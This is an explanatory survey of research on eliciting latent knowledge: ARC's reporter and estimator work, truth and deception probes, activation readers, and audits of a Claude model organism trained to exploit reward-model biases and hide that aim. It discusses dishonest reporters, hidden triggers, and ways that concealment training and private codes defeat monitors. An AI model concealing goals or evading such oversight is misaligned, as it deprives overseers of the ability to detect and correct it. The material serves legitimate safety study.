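A penalty on computing time has a better chance of favoring the direct translator, which can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, whereas the human simulator has to reason from the video again. This advantage disappears if the training questions require only easy reasoning. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, since neither reporter could decode a message in an unbreakable code. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones and left open whether a cleverly chosen set of questions could get around it.

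They also considered penalising a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator can stop once the predictor has computed where the diamond is. But the penalty can favour a dishonest reporter if a thief disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal anything. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as the predictor has computed either that people will believe this or that it is true will finish sooner than an honest one.

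Finally, people could compare the reporter's answers across many situations. If two plans are almost identical and the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is suspicious. But a dishonest reporter could learn to pass all the comparisons people know how to make. For a large enough predictor, this might take less computation than translating honestly.

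These arguments don't prove that the problem is unsolvable. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case. For practical use, the report suggests training many different reporters and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm no person would have raised is probably not just imitating people. This reasoning fails if training has rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms.

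### What remains of universality

The reporter has the same purpose as a universal overseer, and it must still require few extra resources. Finding the dictionary is also a version of the earlier search for bridging hypotheses, which the report calls ontology identification.

But the reporter only has to answer questions that people can already ask and that have a clear answer, rather than know everything the model knows. Suppose someone asks Bob for a random number and he says 7 because of tiny machines in his brain that people know nothing about. The reporter may attribute this to chance. But if machines have replaced Bob's memory and make him say that Paris is the capital of France, the reporter must not say that he learned this at school. The report argues that answering such questions correctly may be enough for safety, because people who remain safe can leave harder questions until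 they understand more.

The report also drops the dominance equation and the observer whose trust it described. Instead, the reporter fails if it gives an answer when the model clearly "knows" a better one. The report does not define knowledge but lists signs of it, such as some part of the model's computation tracking the fact and the model predicting better as a result. This standard is informal in the same way that "reasonable" was in 2019, but the counterexamples avoid borderline cases. For example, a predictor that relies on the presence of a screen to forecast a video clearly knows about the screen.

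Debate and trees of people also have a smaller role. The report assumes these methods work as well as anyone could hope and argues that they still would not produce an honest reporter. Christiano had come to see this remaining problem as the most severe.

### Testing probes for truth

The first well-known experiment on language models used a much simpler reporter. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues trained a probe, a small formula that turns a model's activations into a single number. They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and the probe estimated the probability that each version was true. They trained the probe without correct answers, only to make the two probabilities add up to about 1 and to avoid settling on 50% for both.

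Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to answer wrongly. These results suggested that a model's activations could contain a correct answer the model did not give, and that researchers could find that answer without already knowing it.

However, many things besides truth come in consistent pairs. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Shah and colleagues proved that a probe could get a perfect training score by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. In tests on real models, they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to each question, and the probe often learned to detect which word was there. When the text included a character called Alice giving her opinion of a film review, the probe often reported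 her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This is close to what a human simulator does, because the probe is tracking what someone in the text believes.

Mallen and colleagues created a more direct test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They trained probes on correctly labeled prompts without "Bob" and tested them on prompts with it. They scored each method by how well it ranked true statements above false ones. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in this score between prompts without "Bob" and prompts with it, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

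This supports the simple strategy of training on easy questions, at least when people can express and check the truth. But the quirky models do not test the mismatch between a model's concepts and people's that made the stronger strategies fail in theory. Their training was also unlikely to produce strange ways of representing an answer, since it only taught them to switch between right answers and a fixed kind of error.

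Later probes detected deception in less artificial settings. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a language model with 70 billion weights in situations such as concealing insider trading. Their probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. They still judged this insufficient for a robust defence. If 100 out of a million responses are deceptive, such a probe catches almost all of them but also flags about 10,000 honest ones.

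A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Researchers have since trained language models to answer open-ended questions about activations, while ARC took a different approach.

### Estimates that nobody has to understand

A visitor to ARC recalled in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that the problem of latent knowledge made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. By then, ARC was working on how to calculate a network's behaviour from its weights.

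This work grew out of the theory of heuristic arguments, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by making simplifying assumptions, such as treating two events as independent when they have no known connection. It is not a proof, and a newly discovered connection can change the estimate. ARC works from the belief that whenever such an estimate is badly wrong, some further structure explains why.

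A mechanistic estimator applies this idea to a program or network. It deduces average behavior from a description of the computation, such as the network's weights, without assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a program has 1,024 possible inputs, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information gives 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because it still uses 0 as its estimate for the other 924 inputs. To reach 1, it needs an explanation of why the program always outputs 1.

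This caution matters when a model may be deceptive. The explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network. An algorithm, rather than a person, would take it as input and return a number, such as the probability of a catastrophe.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how one could estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never appears in a test. Suppose a detector counts an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 10¹⁸, so finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each chance separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and could need even fewer by analysing the conditions themselves.

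The estimate is reliable only if the three conditions are independent. If a hidden trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048, makes them all true together, the real chance could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The explanation therefore has to include the trigger.

### The Matching Sampling Principle

ARC's conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling if it has the right explanation. For every network design, there should be an estimator G that works for every setting of the weights θ, given an explanation π not much longer than the weights. The estimator may take about as long as running the network 1/ε² times, and its error must satisfy

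𝔼_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − 𝔼_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² 𝔼_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

M_θ is the network, *x* is a random input, and Var is the output's variance. The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, the estimator gets as much time as about 10,000 runs of the network take. If the variance is 0.25, the estimator's average squared error may be at most 0.000025, a typical error of about 0.005.

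The second input, *c*, selects one of many questions about the network, and the estimator has to do well on average across them. Without *c*, the explanation could just contain the answer.

ARC illustrates why the principle might hold with a circuit that takes 100 binary digits and outputs 1 about 49% of the time, when a rough argument predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes around 10,000 runs. But the output might depend only on the first ten digits, with 502 of their 1,024 combinations producing a 1. An estimator that learns which digits matter can then check all 1,024 combinations and calculate the exact probability.

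The principle is only that a good explanation exists, so ARC also has a version in which a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as it goes. This could take about as much computation as the training itself. Access to the training process may be essential, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing practical beyond its inputs and outputs. Hubinger's table of deceptive answers led to a similar conclusion about universal overseers.

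The principle remains unproven, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". But the principle gives the researchers a standard they can test, which they lacked when they were asking what a model "really knows".

### Results for untrained networks

By late 2025, ARC had estimators that were competitive with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as how often a random input satisfies a large set of random conditions. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extended this work to neural networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple layered network in which each unit receives numbers from every unit in the previous layer. The networks they studied had random weights, as networks do before training.

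Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of each layer's activations in turn. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which include the average of each activation, how much each varies, and how groups of activations vary together. Including larger groups makes the description more accurate but takes longer to compute.

A single unit with weights of 0.5 and −1 illustrates the basic step. Its two inputs are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their weighted sum also has an average of 0, and its variance is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. If the unit replaces negative sums with 0, its average output is √(1.25/(2π)), or about 0.446. This calculation doesn't require running any inputs through the unit. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.0065.

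Wu and colleagues proved that, for a wide enough network with a fixed number of layers, their best method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given small error, by a factor proportional to the number of units in a layer. The proof covers a restricted class of functions inside the units, but the experiments used a standard function. With 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the advantage in running time is smaller with the current software.

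The method did especially well on rare events. One test estimated the probability that an output unit's value would rise above 3. With the same amount of arithmetic, sampling could run 5,695 inputs, so for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695 it was worse than guessing zero. The new method had an error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about 1 in 570,000. It beat the alternatives until events were almost 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, or about 1 in 57 million.

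Engineers could train a model to reduce such an estimate so that it avoids a failure that never occurred in training. As a first test, the researchers used their estimates to train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate one with 16 units per layer and random weights. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method's guarantees cover only random weights.

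### The distance to large models

Training produces the structure that makes a model capable or dangerous, including any plans it might conceal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not yet know how to find that structure and describe it to an estimator. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial example. ARC has come closest with a network that has a single very wide hidden layer, in which only the weights after that layer are trained. By late 2025 it had made progress on this case but had not solved it.

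Earlier work by Wu and Hilton used small trained models. Hilton explained in the talk *Low probability estimation* that methods using a language model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs more accurately than plain sampling. But the most accurate methods searched for inputs that produced the output, which would not help with a trigger that nobody can construct.

Depth is another obstacle, since large language models have dozens of layers. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, announced a contest to improve the estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The contest starts with random networks. AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

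Real inputs are also messier than random numbers. No one can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for homework help. ARC is willing to learn this from samples, because training might have selected the model's weights to look good but did not select people's requests. The estimator would still have to deduce what the model does with those requests.

Even a perfect estimator would need a detector that recognises a catastrophe, and a more capable target model might fool that detector. In the vault example, a detector given only the video would report that the diamond was safe. ARC hopes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would detect when a familiar result has an unfamiliar cause, such as a picture of a diamond that comes from a screen. Nobody has yet stated this idea as a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on estimation,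 so the question that began the work on latent knowledge is still open.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he pointed out that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks it very likely that such behaviour has a good explanation. He gives a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the model was. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

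## Language models trained to read activations, 2024 to 2026

An activation reader is a language model trained to put another model's activations into words. People can ask it about anything they can describe, whereas a probe answers only the question it was trained for and ARC's estimators return a number. Activation readers are the closest thing anyone has built to the reporter in the SmartVault example.

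A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each layer then updates every token's list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, each list has 4,096 numbers at every layer. A list from the middle of one copy of the model can therefore replace a token's list at the start of another copy, and the second copy can process it as if it came from a token in its prompt.

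An untrained copy of the model often interprets activations poorly, because activations from the middle of the network differ from those that represent words at the start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes training the copy to read them as the remedy.

### Questions with known answers

Training a reader requires activations paired with questions and known answers. To get these, *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) controlled what the target model's activations represented by putting an instruction in its prompt, such as to talk like a pirate, before an ordinary conversation. Another language model wrote the instructions, along with questions and answers about how the target would behave. This produced 16,732 training examples. The reader, a copy of the target, received activations from the target's 15th layer in place of some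 of its own input, followed by a question. Training made the reader more likely to give the known answer.

In some examples, the reader got activations from the conversation but not from the instruction. To answer that the assistant would talk like a pirate, the reader had to use information from the instruction that the target had carried forward into the conversation's activations.

This has the same weakness as training a reporter on situations people understand. Researchers know the training answers because they wrote them into the prompt, but an overseer needs answers that nobody has written down. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this kind of generalisation among the method's technical challenges. A reader could also use what researchers call text inversion, working out the target's text from the activations and then answering as anyone who had read it would. Like the human simulator,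 such a reader could do well on the training questions without giving an overseer any new information.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether more varied training would produce readers that work on tasks unlike those they were trained on. They trained readers for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

The reader's prompt contains the number of the layer, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the reader's second layer, the software adds each activation to its placeholder's list:

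h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's list, v is the activation, and the double bars mean length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 100) then shrinks to (0, 5), and adding it to h gives (3, 9). This scaling lets one reader take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without anyone adjusting the scale by hand.

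The training set had about a million examples. Some were Pan and colleagues' questions about hidden instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review was positive. The new part was a context task, in which the reader model got the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and had to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. Any text supplies the answers, so nobody has to write them. When the team held the total at 400,000 examples, a mixture that included the context task did better on most measures than questions alone, and the full million did better still.

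One test used 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Other researchers had fine-tuned (further trained) each copy to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever using it. The reader, which was trained only on activations from the original Gemma, named the word correctly 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. In another test, where the target followed instructions hidden in an encoded string, the reader scored 59% against 52%.

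These are large gains for a method that requires only one question. But each copy uses its secret word to choose hints, so it contains information about the word, and the reader identified the word only 21% of the time. A universal overseer would need to be far more accurate.

The second main test was whether a reader could detect that fine-tuning had made a model misaligned. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, with an equal amount of ordinary conversation mixed into the training data. They ran each model and its original on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and asked the reader to describe what was happening in the text. An AI agent then guessed from the description what the fine-tuning had done.

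The agent's guesses scored an average of 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky finance, even if it did not notice anything wrong with the model. Only one of the six models misbehaved on unrelated questions, so higher scores may not have been possible. The test therefore shows that a reader can identify what a model was fine-tuned on, but not that it can recognise misalignment.

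A further experiment tested whether the reader could do more than reconstruct the target's input text, which is known as text inversion. The team invented 100 people, each with a favourite food, a country of origin and four other attributes, and fine-tuned models on their biographies. The target then received only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the reader had to name Maria's favourite food. The reader could not find the answer by reconstructing that sentence, because the sentence does not contain it.

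The readers of the three open models were right about 14% of the time, against about 5% for untrained copies, and the reader of Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of such questions when someone asked them directly. Part of this gap may arise because a model that has just read a name has not yet retrieved the person's favourite food, so the answer is not in its activations. A universal overseer would still have to be able to give the answer, because the model can produce it as soon as someone asks.

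### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A reader trained on known answers is limited to subjects where researchers can supply them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, largely removed this limit by training two models together at Anthropic. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a text of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If it succeeds, the text must have contained most of the information in the activation.

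The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation in place of one token. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, which for the Claude models is usually about two-thirds of the way through the target. It reads the description, and a final trainable formula converts its activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

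Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

L = 𝔼_h 𝔼_z [‖h − AR(z)‖²]

In this formula, h is an activation that the target computed on ordinary text, z is the verbaliser's description of it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. If h is (0.6, 0.8) and AR(z) is (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

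A loss of 0.08 could be good or bad, depending on how much activations differ from one another. The researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / 𝔼_h[‖h − h̄‖²]

The denominator is the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄. For example, if that loss is 0.5 and the trained pair's loss is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The FVE would be 1 for a perfect pair and 0 for one that always guessed the average.

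### Training the pair

If the verbaliser and reconstructor start as plain copies of the target, the verbaliser produces nonsense when it first receives an activation, so the researchers first trained both on summaries. To write the summaries, they cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use there to predict what came next. In one example, a history of the Korean court breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's summary includes the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbaliser learned to produce each summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this training, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4.

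After the warm start, each training step works as follows:

1. The verbaliser writes descriptions of a batch of activations.
2. The reconstructor guesses each activation from its description.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that led to good guesses.
4. Ordinary regression moves the reconstructor's guesses closer to the original activations.

The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it affects the loss only through its choice of words. In the versions for publicly available models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training compares the resulting reconstruction errors. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, the average is 0.25, so training favours the fourth and discourages the first. The reconstructor is simpler to train because the correct output for each description is known to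 be the original activation. Each training step updates both models, and the reconstructor is treated as fixed when calculating the verbaliser's reward for that step.

The FVE rises by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles, and the fully trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised it from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The warm start, which trained the verbaliser only to imitate summaries, had therefore already produced more than half of the final score.

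The descriptions also became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the readers of three Claude models on five tasks with known answers, and scores improved over training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the score of Claude Opus 4.6's reader on one classification task rose from 83% to 86%. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a shorter account for general readers, also reports that the explanations were "not insightful" at first and improved along with the reconstructions.

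### What removing the questions gains

A verbaliser can train on any text the target can process, and it may mention things that no one thought to ask about. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker well before it replied. An investigator with a question-answering reader would have had to suspect this already to ask about it. An unprompted mention of Russian is also stronger evidence than a "yes" to a question about Russian, because the question gives the reader a hint and the reader could guess "yes" without using the activation.

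It is less clear that this training improves a reader's general understanding of activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalisers from several stages of training and trained them to answer questions. All of them beat a copy of Opus 4.6 trained only on the questions. But more reinforcement learning did not consistently help, and a model first trained to reproduce the tokens before an activation was often just as good and took less compute to train. The main benefit seems to be that the reader selects what to report.

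Because of the summaries, the method also relies partly on human or AI guesses about what activations contain. Claude Opus 4.5 saw the text but not the activations, so it had to imagine what a model reading that text would be processing. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings lasted through the rest of training.

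### Why the text need not be true

The loss compares the original activation with the rebuilt one, so it does not measure whether the verbaliser's text is true. If the verbaliser swapped the words "safe" and "dangerous" and the reconstructor interpreted them in the same swapped way, the rebuilt activations and the loss would be unchanged. The direct translator and the human simulator posed the same problem because both could get the same training score.

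The words stay close to their usual meanings because the warm start gives the pair ordinary English to begin with, and a penalty during reinforcement learning limits how far the verbaliser drifts. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text even as the FVE rose. The finished versions show little sign of using a private code. For example, translating their descriptions into French caused only a small drop in FVE. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when the researcher Anurin gave one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor, they remained usable. The loss was equal to roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

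Descriptions in ordinary English can still be false. If a passage is about the Joseon court and the verbaliser names a king the passage doesn't mention, the name may help the reconstructor by indicating the right dynasty. Training would then reward the false detail, and trained verbalisers do make false statements of this kind.

A description can also identify an activation without explaining it. The researcher Chalnev independently developed a similar pair of models, whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, rather than that the descriptions were good. Simple probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

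### Text that the target itself can check

The swapped words would be noticed if the target processed them. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a reader to write a text that should produce a given activation, rather than describe the activation. They run the text through the unchanged target and compare the resulting activations with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training rewards the reader for the highest similarity reached in the last 16 tokens of its text, so it needs neither labelled answers nor a reconstructor that might learn a private code.

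They built one such reader for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. After they subtracted the average activation, a single text reached a similarity of 0.80, and the best of 64 texts reached 0.87. The best match from a search through 10 million tokens of existing text reached 0.60, and natural language autoencoders reached 0.64 to 0.74.

The method can also measure coverage, meaning how much of what a model represents a reader can reach. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation into a few patterns, called features, from a large learned dictionary. One feature might respond to city names. The reader wrote eight texts for each feature held back from training, and at least one of them triggered the feature in 89% of cases. The method never triggered 6.5% of the features.

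This is useful because anyone can list the features the reader failed to trigger, whereas a description doesn't show what it leaves out. But the 89% covers only patterns in the dictionary, and sparse autoencoders can also miss things. Triggering a feature is also easier than explaining it. When an AI system had to describe features from example texts, it did worse with this reader's texts than with passages from existing documents.

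A test with hidden triggers exposed a more serious gap. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made 48 small modifications to the model, each of which made it produce certain words after a trigger. The trigger was a word such as "Norway" in 32 modifications and a three-digit code such as 864 in the other 16. They gave the reader the direction that each modification used to detect its trigger. For the word triggers, about 69% of the reader's texts named the word. None of its texts for the code triggers named the code, even though the modified models responded to the right code 95% of the time.

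An engineer could find a three-digit code by trying all 1,000 possibilities, but that would not work for a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048.

### Using one reader on several models

Each of these readers was trained on the activations of one model. Companies that sell models often fine-tune them for different purposes, so an auditor is likely to receive a copy that the reader was not trained on. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training a new verbaliser for each copy would cost more than the audit, and applies the original verbaliser, unchanged, to the fine-tuned copies.

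This seems to work when the fine-tuning is light. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model tested. The verbalisers recovered the secret word for most of the models that gave hints about one, using the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. They were worse than the best existing methods at finding signs of misalignment. More extensive training could change a model's representations much more than the fine-tuning in these tests did.

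Using a reader on an unrelated model is harder. The two models' activations may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the 500th number in one has no particular connection with the 500th in the other. The reader therefore needs a converter, usually a matrix of weights learned in training.

### Whether a model reads itself best

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) test what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them. If the hypothesis holds, a stronger model may not be the best choice to read a weaker one.

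In the main experiment, several explainers learned to describe Llama-3.1-8B's sparse-autoencoder features from existing descriptions. An AI judge scored their descriptions of new features against the existing ones. The researchers also tested the explainers on whole activations, which had not appeared in training. Another model used each description to predict where in a text the activation pattern would be strong, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Both scores are out of 100.

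| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained converter at the start | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained converter | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with no training as an explainer | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The 70-billion-weight model explained the small model less well than the small model explained itself, and the difference was largest on whole activations. There, even with a pre-trained converter, the larger model scored below the untrained small model, although the untrained model's score is the best of five attempts. Only a small set of added weights was trained in the larger model, but this does not explain the result, because the small model did just as well when trained the same way.

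The earlier Llama did as well as the target, so an explainer does not have to be an exact copy of the target. Its performance seems to depend on how similar its activations are to the target's. Pre-training the converter to match the two models' activations raised the large model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8, and a better converter might close more of the gap.

In two other tasks, the explainer had to predict the effect of a change to the target's computation. In one, the researchers ran Qwen3-8B on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and what the new answer would be. Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 64% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B was right about Qwen3-8B 54% of the time. In the other task, the target answered a multiple-choice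 question that came with a hint, and the explainer had to predict what the target would have answered without the hint. Qwen3-8B scored 83% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 58%. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored only 5% on the first task and 9% on the second.

Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final judge score, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

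Li and colleagues kept the target fixed and trained only the explainer, so after training the explainer was no longer the same as the model it explained. The answers in the first experiment also came from other interpretability methods, which make mistakes. The evidence therefore favours building the explainer from the target rather than from a different model, at least for models of this size, but it does not show that models have accurate self-knowledge before explainer training.

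### A copy of the target as its overseer

Li and colleagues' results give some support to the practical version of Christiano's 2019 definition, in which the overseer shares weights and activations with the target throughout its training. In their experiments, a model that shared the target's weights did better than one with almost nine times as many parameters.

Current readers get much less access than Christiano had in mind. Engineers make a reader by copying the finished target and training the copy separately, usually on activations from one or a few layers. The reader does not follow the target's training, so it could miss the origin of something like Hubinger's table of deceptive answers. It also receives what the target has computed at one point without the steps that led there.

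Building a reader from the target also raises Hubinger's recursion problem again, because a copy of a deceptive model might hide the deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may report honestly even if the target would not, since training rewards it for putting as much of the activation as possible into words. This is a good reason to expect it to report whatever takes up a large part of the activation, but a weaker reason to expect it to report small, important details. If a hidden plan accounted for 1% of the variance, leaving it out would lower the FVE by only about 0.01, and a pair with an FVE of 0.7 already leaves out 30% of the variance. A reader built from a different model would be less likely to share the target's motives, but Li and colleagues' evidence suggests it would also interpret the activations less well.

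Christiano wanted the overseer to need only slightly more computation than the target. A verbaliser is as large as its target and writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a text takes roughly 500 times as much generation as writing the text did. A 10,000-token transcript would need 5 million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this about the practical limit for a single transcript, and many of the transcripts in their audits were longer, so the auditors had to choose which tokens to read.

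## What activation readers found in audits, 2025 and 2026

An alignment audit investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Even one revealing description from a verbaliser can give auditors a hypothesis to check in other ways. In most audits, nobody knows in advance what there is to find, so nobody can tell how much the auditors missed. Researchers therefore also audit model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known flaw.

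### A model with a planted secret

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose secret aim is to exploit biases in reward models. A reward model learns from people's ratings to score answers, and engineers use its scores to train another model. If the reward model has a bias, such as overrating long answers, the other model can get higher scores by exploiting the bias than by giving better answers.

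The researchers first trained the model organism on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others could hurt people, such as an aversion to advising anyone to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. One of the invented biases is a very low score for any answer that admits that flaws in training may affect a model's behaviour, so a model that seeks high scores has a reason not to disclose the others.

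The model has learned why it puts chocolate in recipes but does not give the reason when asked. This makes it a good test of whether an overseer can recover what the target model has learned, because auditors have to discover the reason behind the odd behaviours as well as the behaviours themselves.

Four teams of people investigated the organism. Two techniques worked because the model had learned to keep its secret only when speaking as the assistant. In one, the model writes the user's next message, and 1.2% of these messages revealed something about reward-model biases. In the other, the model completes a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, and 11.4% of the completions did. Some interpretability tools could also reveal the secret, but Anthropic reports that they did so by helping auditors trace the behaviour back to the training data.

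In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the organism from Llama-3.3-70B and trained it against an automated questioner that kept looking for new ways to make it confess. After this more thorough training in concealment, both techniques almost never worked. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama had a feature that was active wherever the new model exploited a bias. But in the original model this feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and the researchers were unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the secret.

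### Agents as auditors

A person can investigate the organism only once, because afterwards they know the answer. People also differ in skill, so it is hard to tell whether a success came from the tool or the auditor. An AI agent can repeat the investigation from the same starting state hundreds of times. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an investigator agent that could talk to a target model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the answer 13% of the time under realistic conditions.

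The agent often fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If single runs were independent, ten would have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report, but someone would still have to work out which report to believe. The researchers had developed the agent on this organism, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

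The agent's success depended on interpretability tools and a search of the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the 2025 agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the organism, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The tool may therefore have been an indirect way to search for incriminating documents. Auditors of a real model can't count on such documents, because the data that caused a problem may be extremely rare or may not exist in any one place.

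### The same test with a verbaliser

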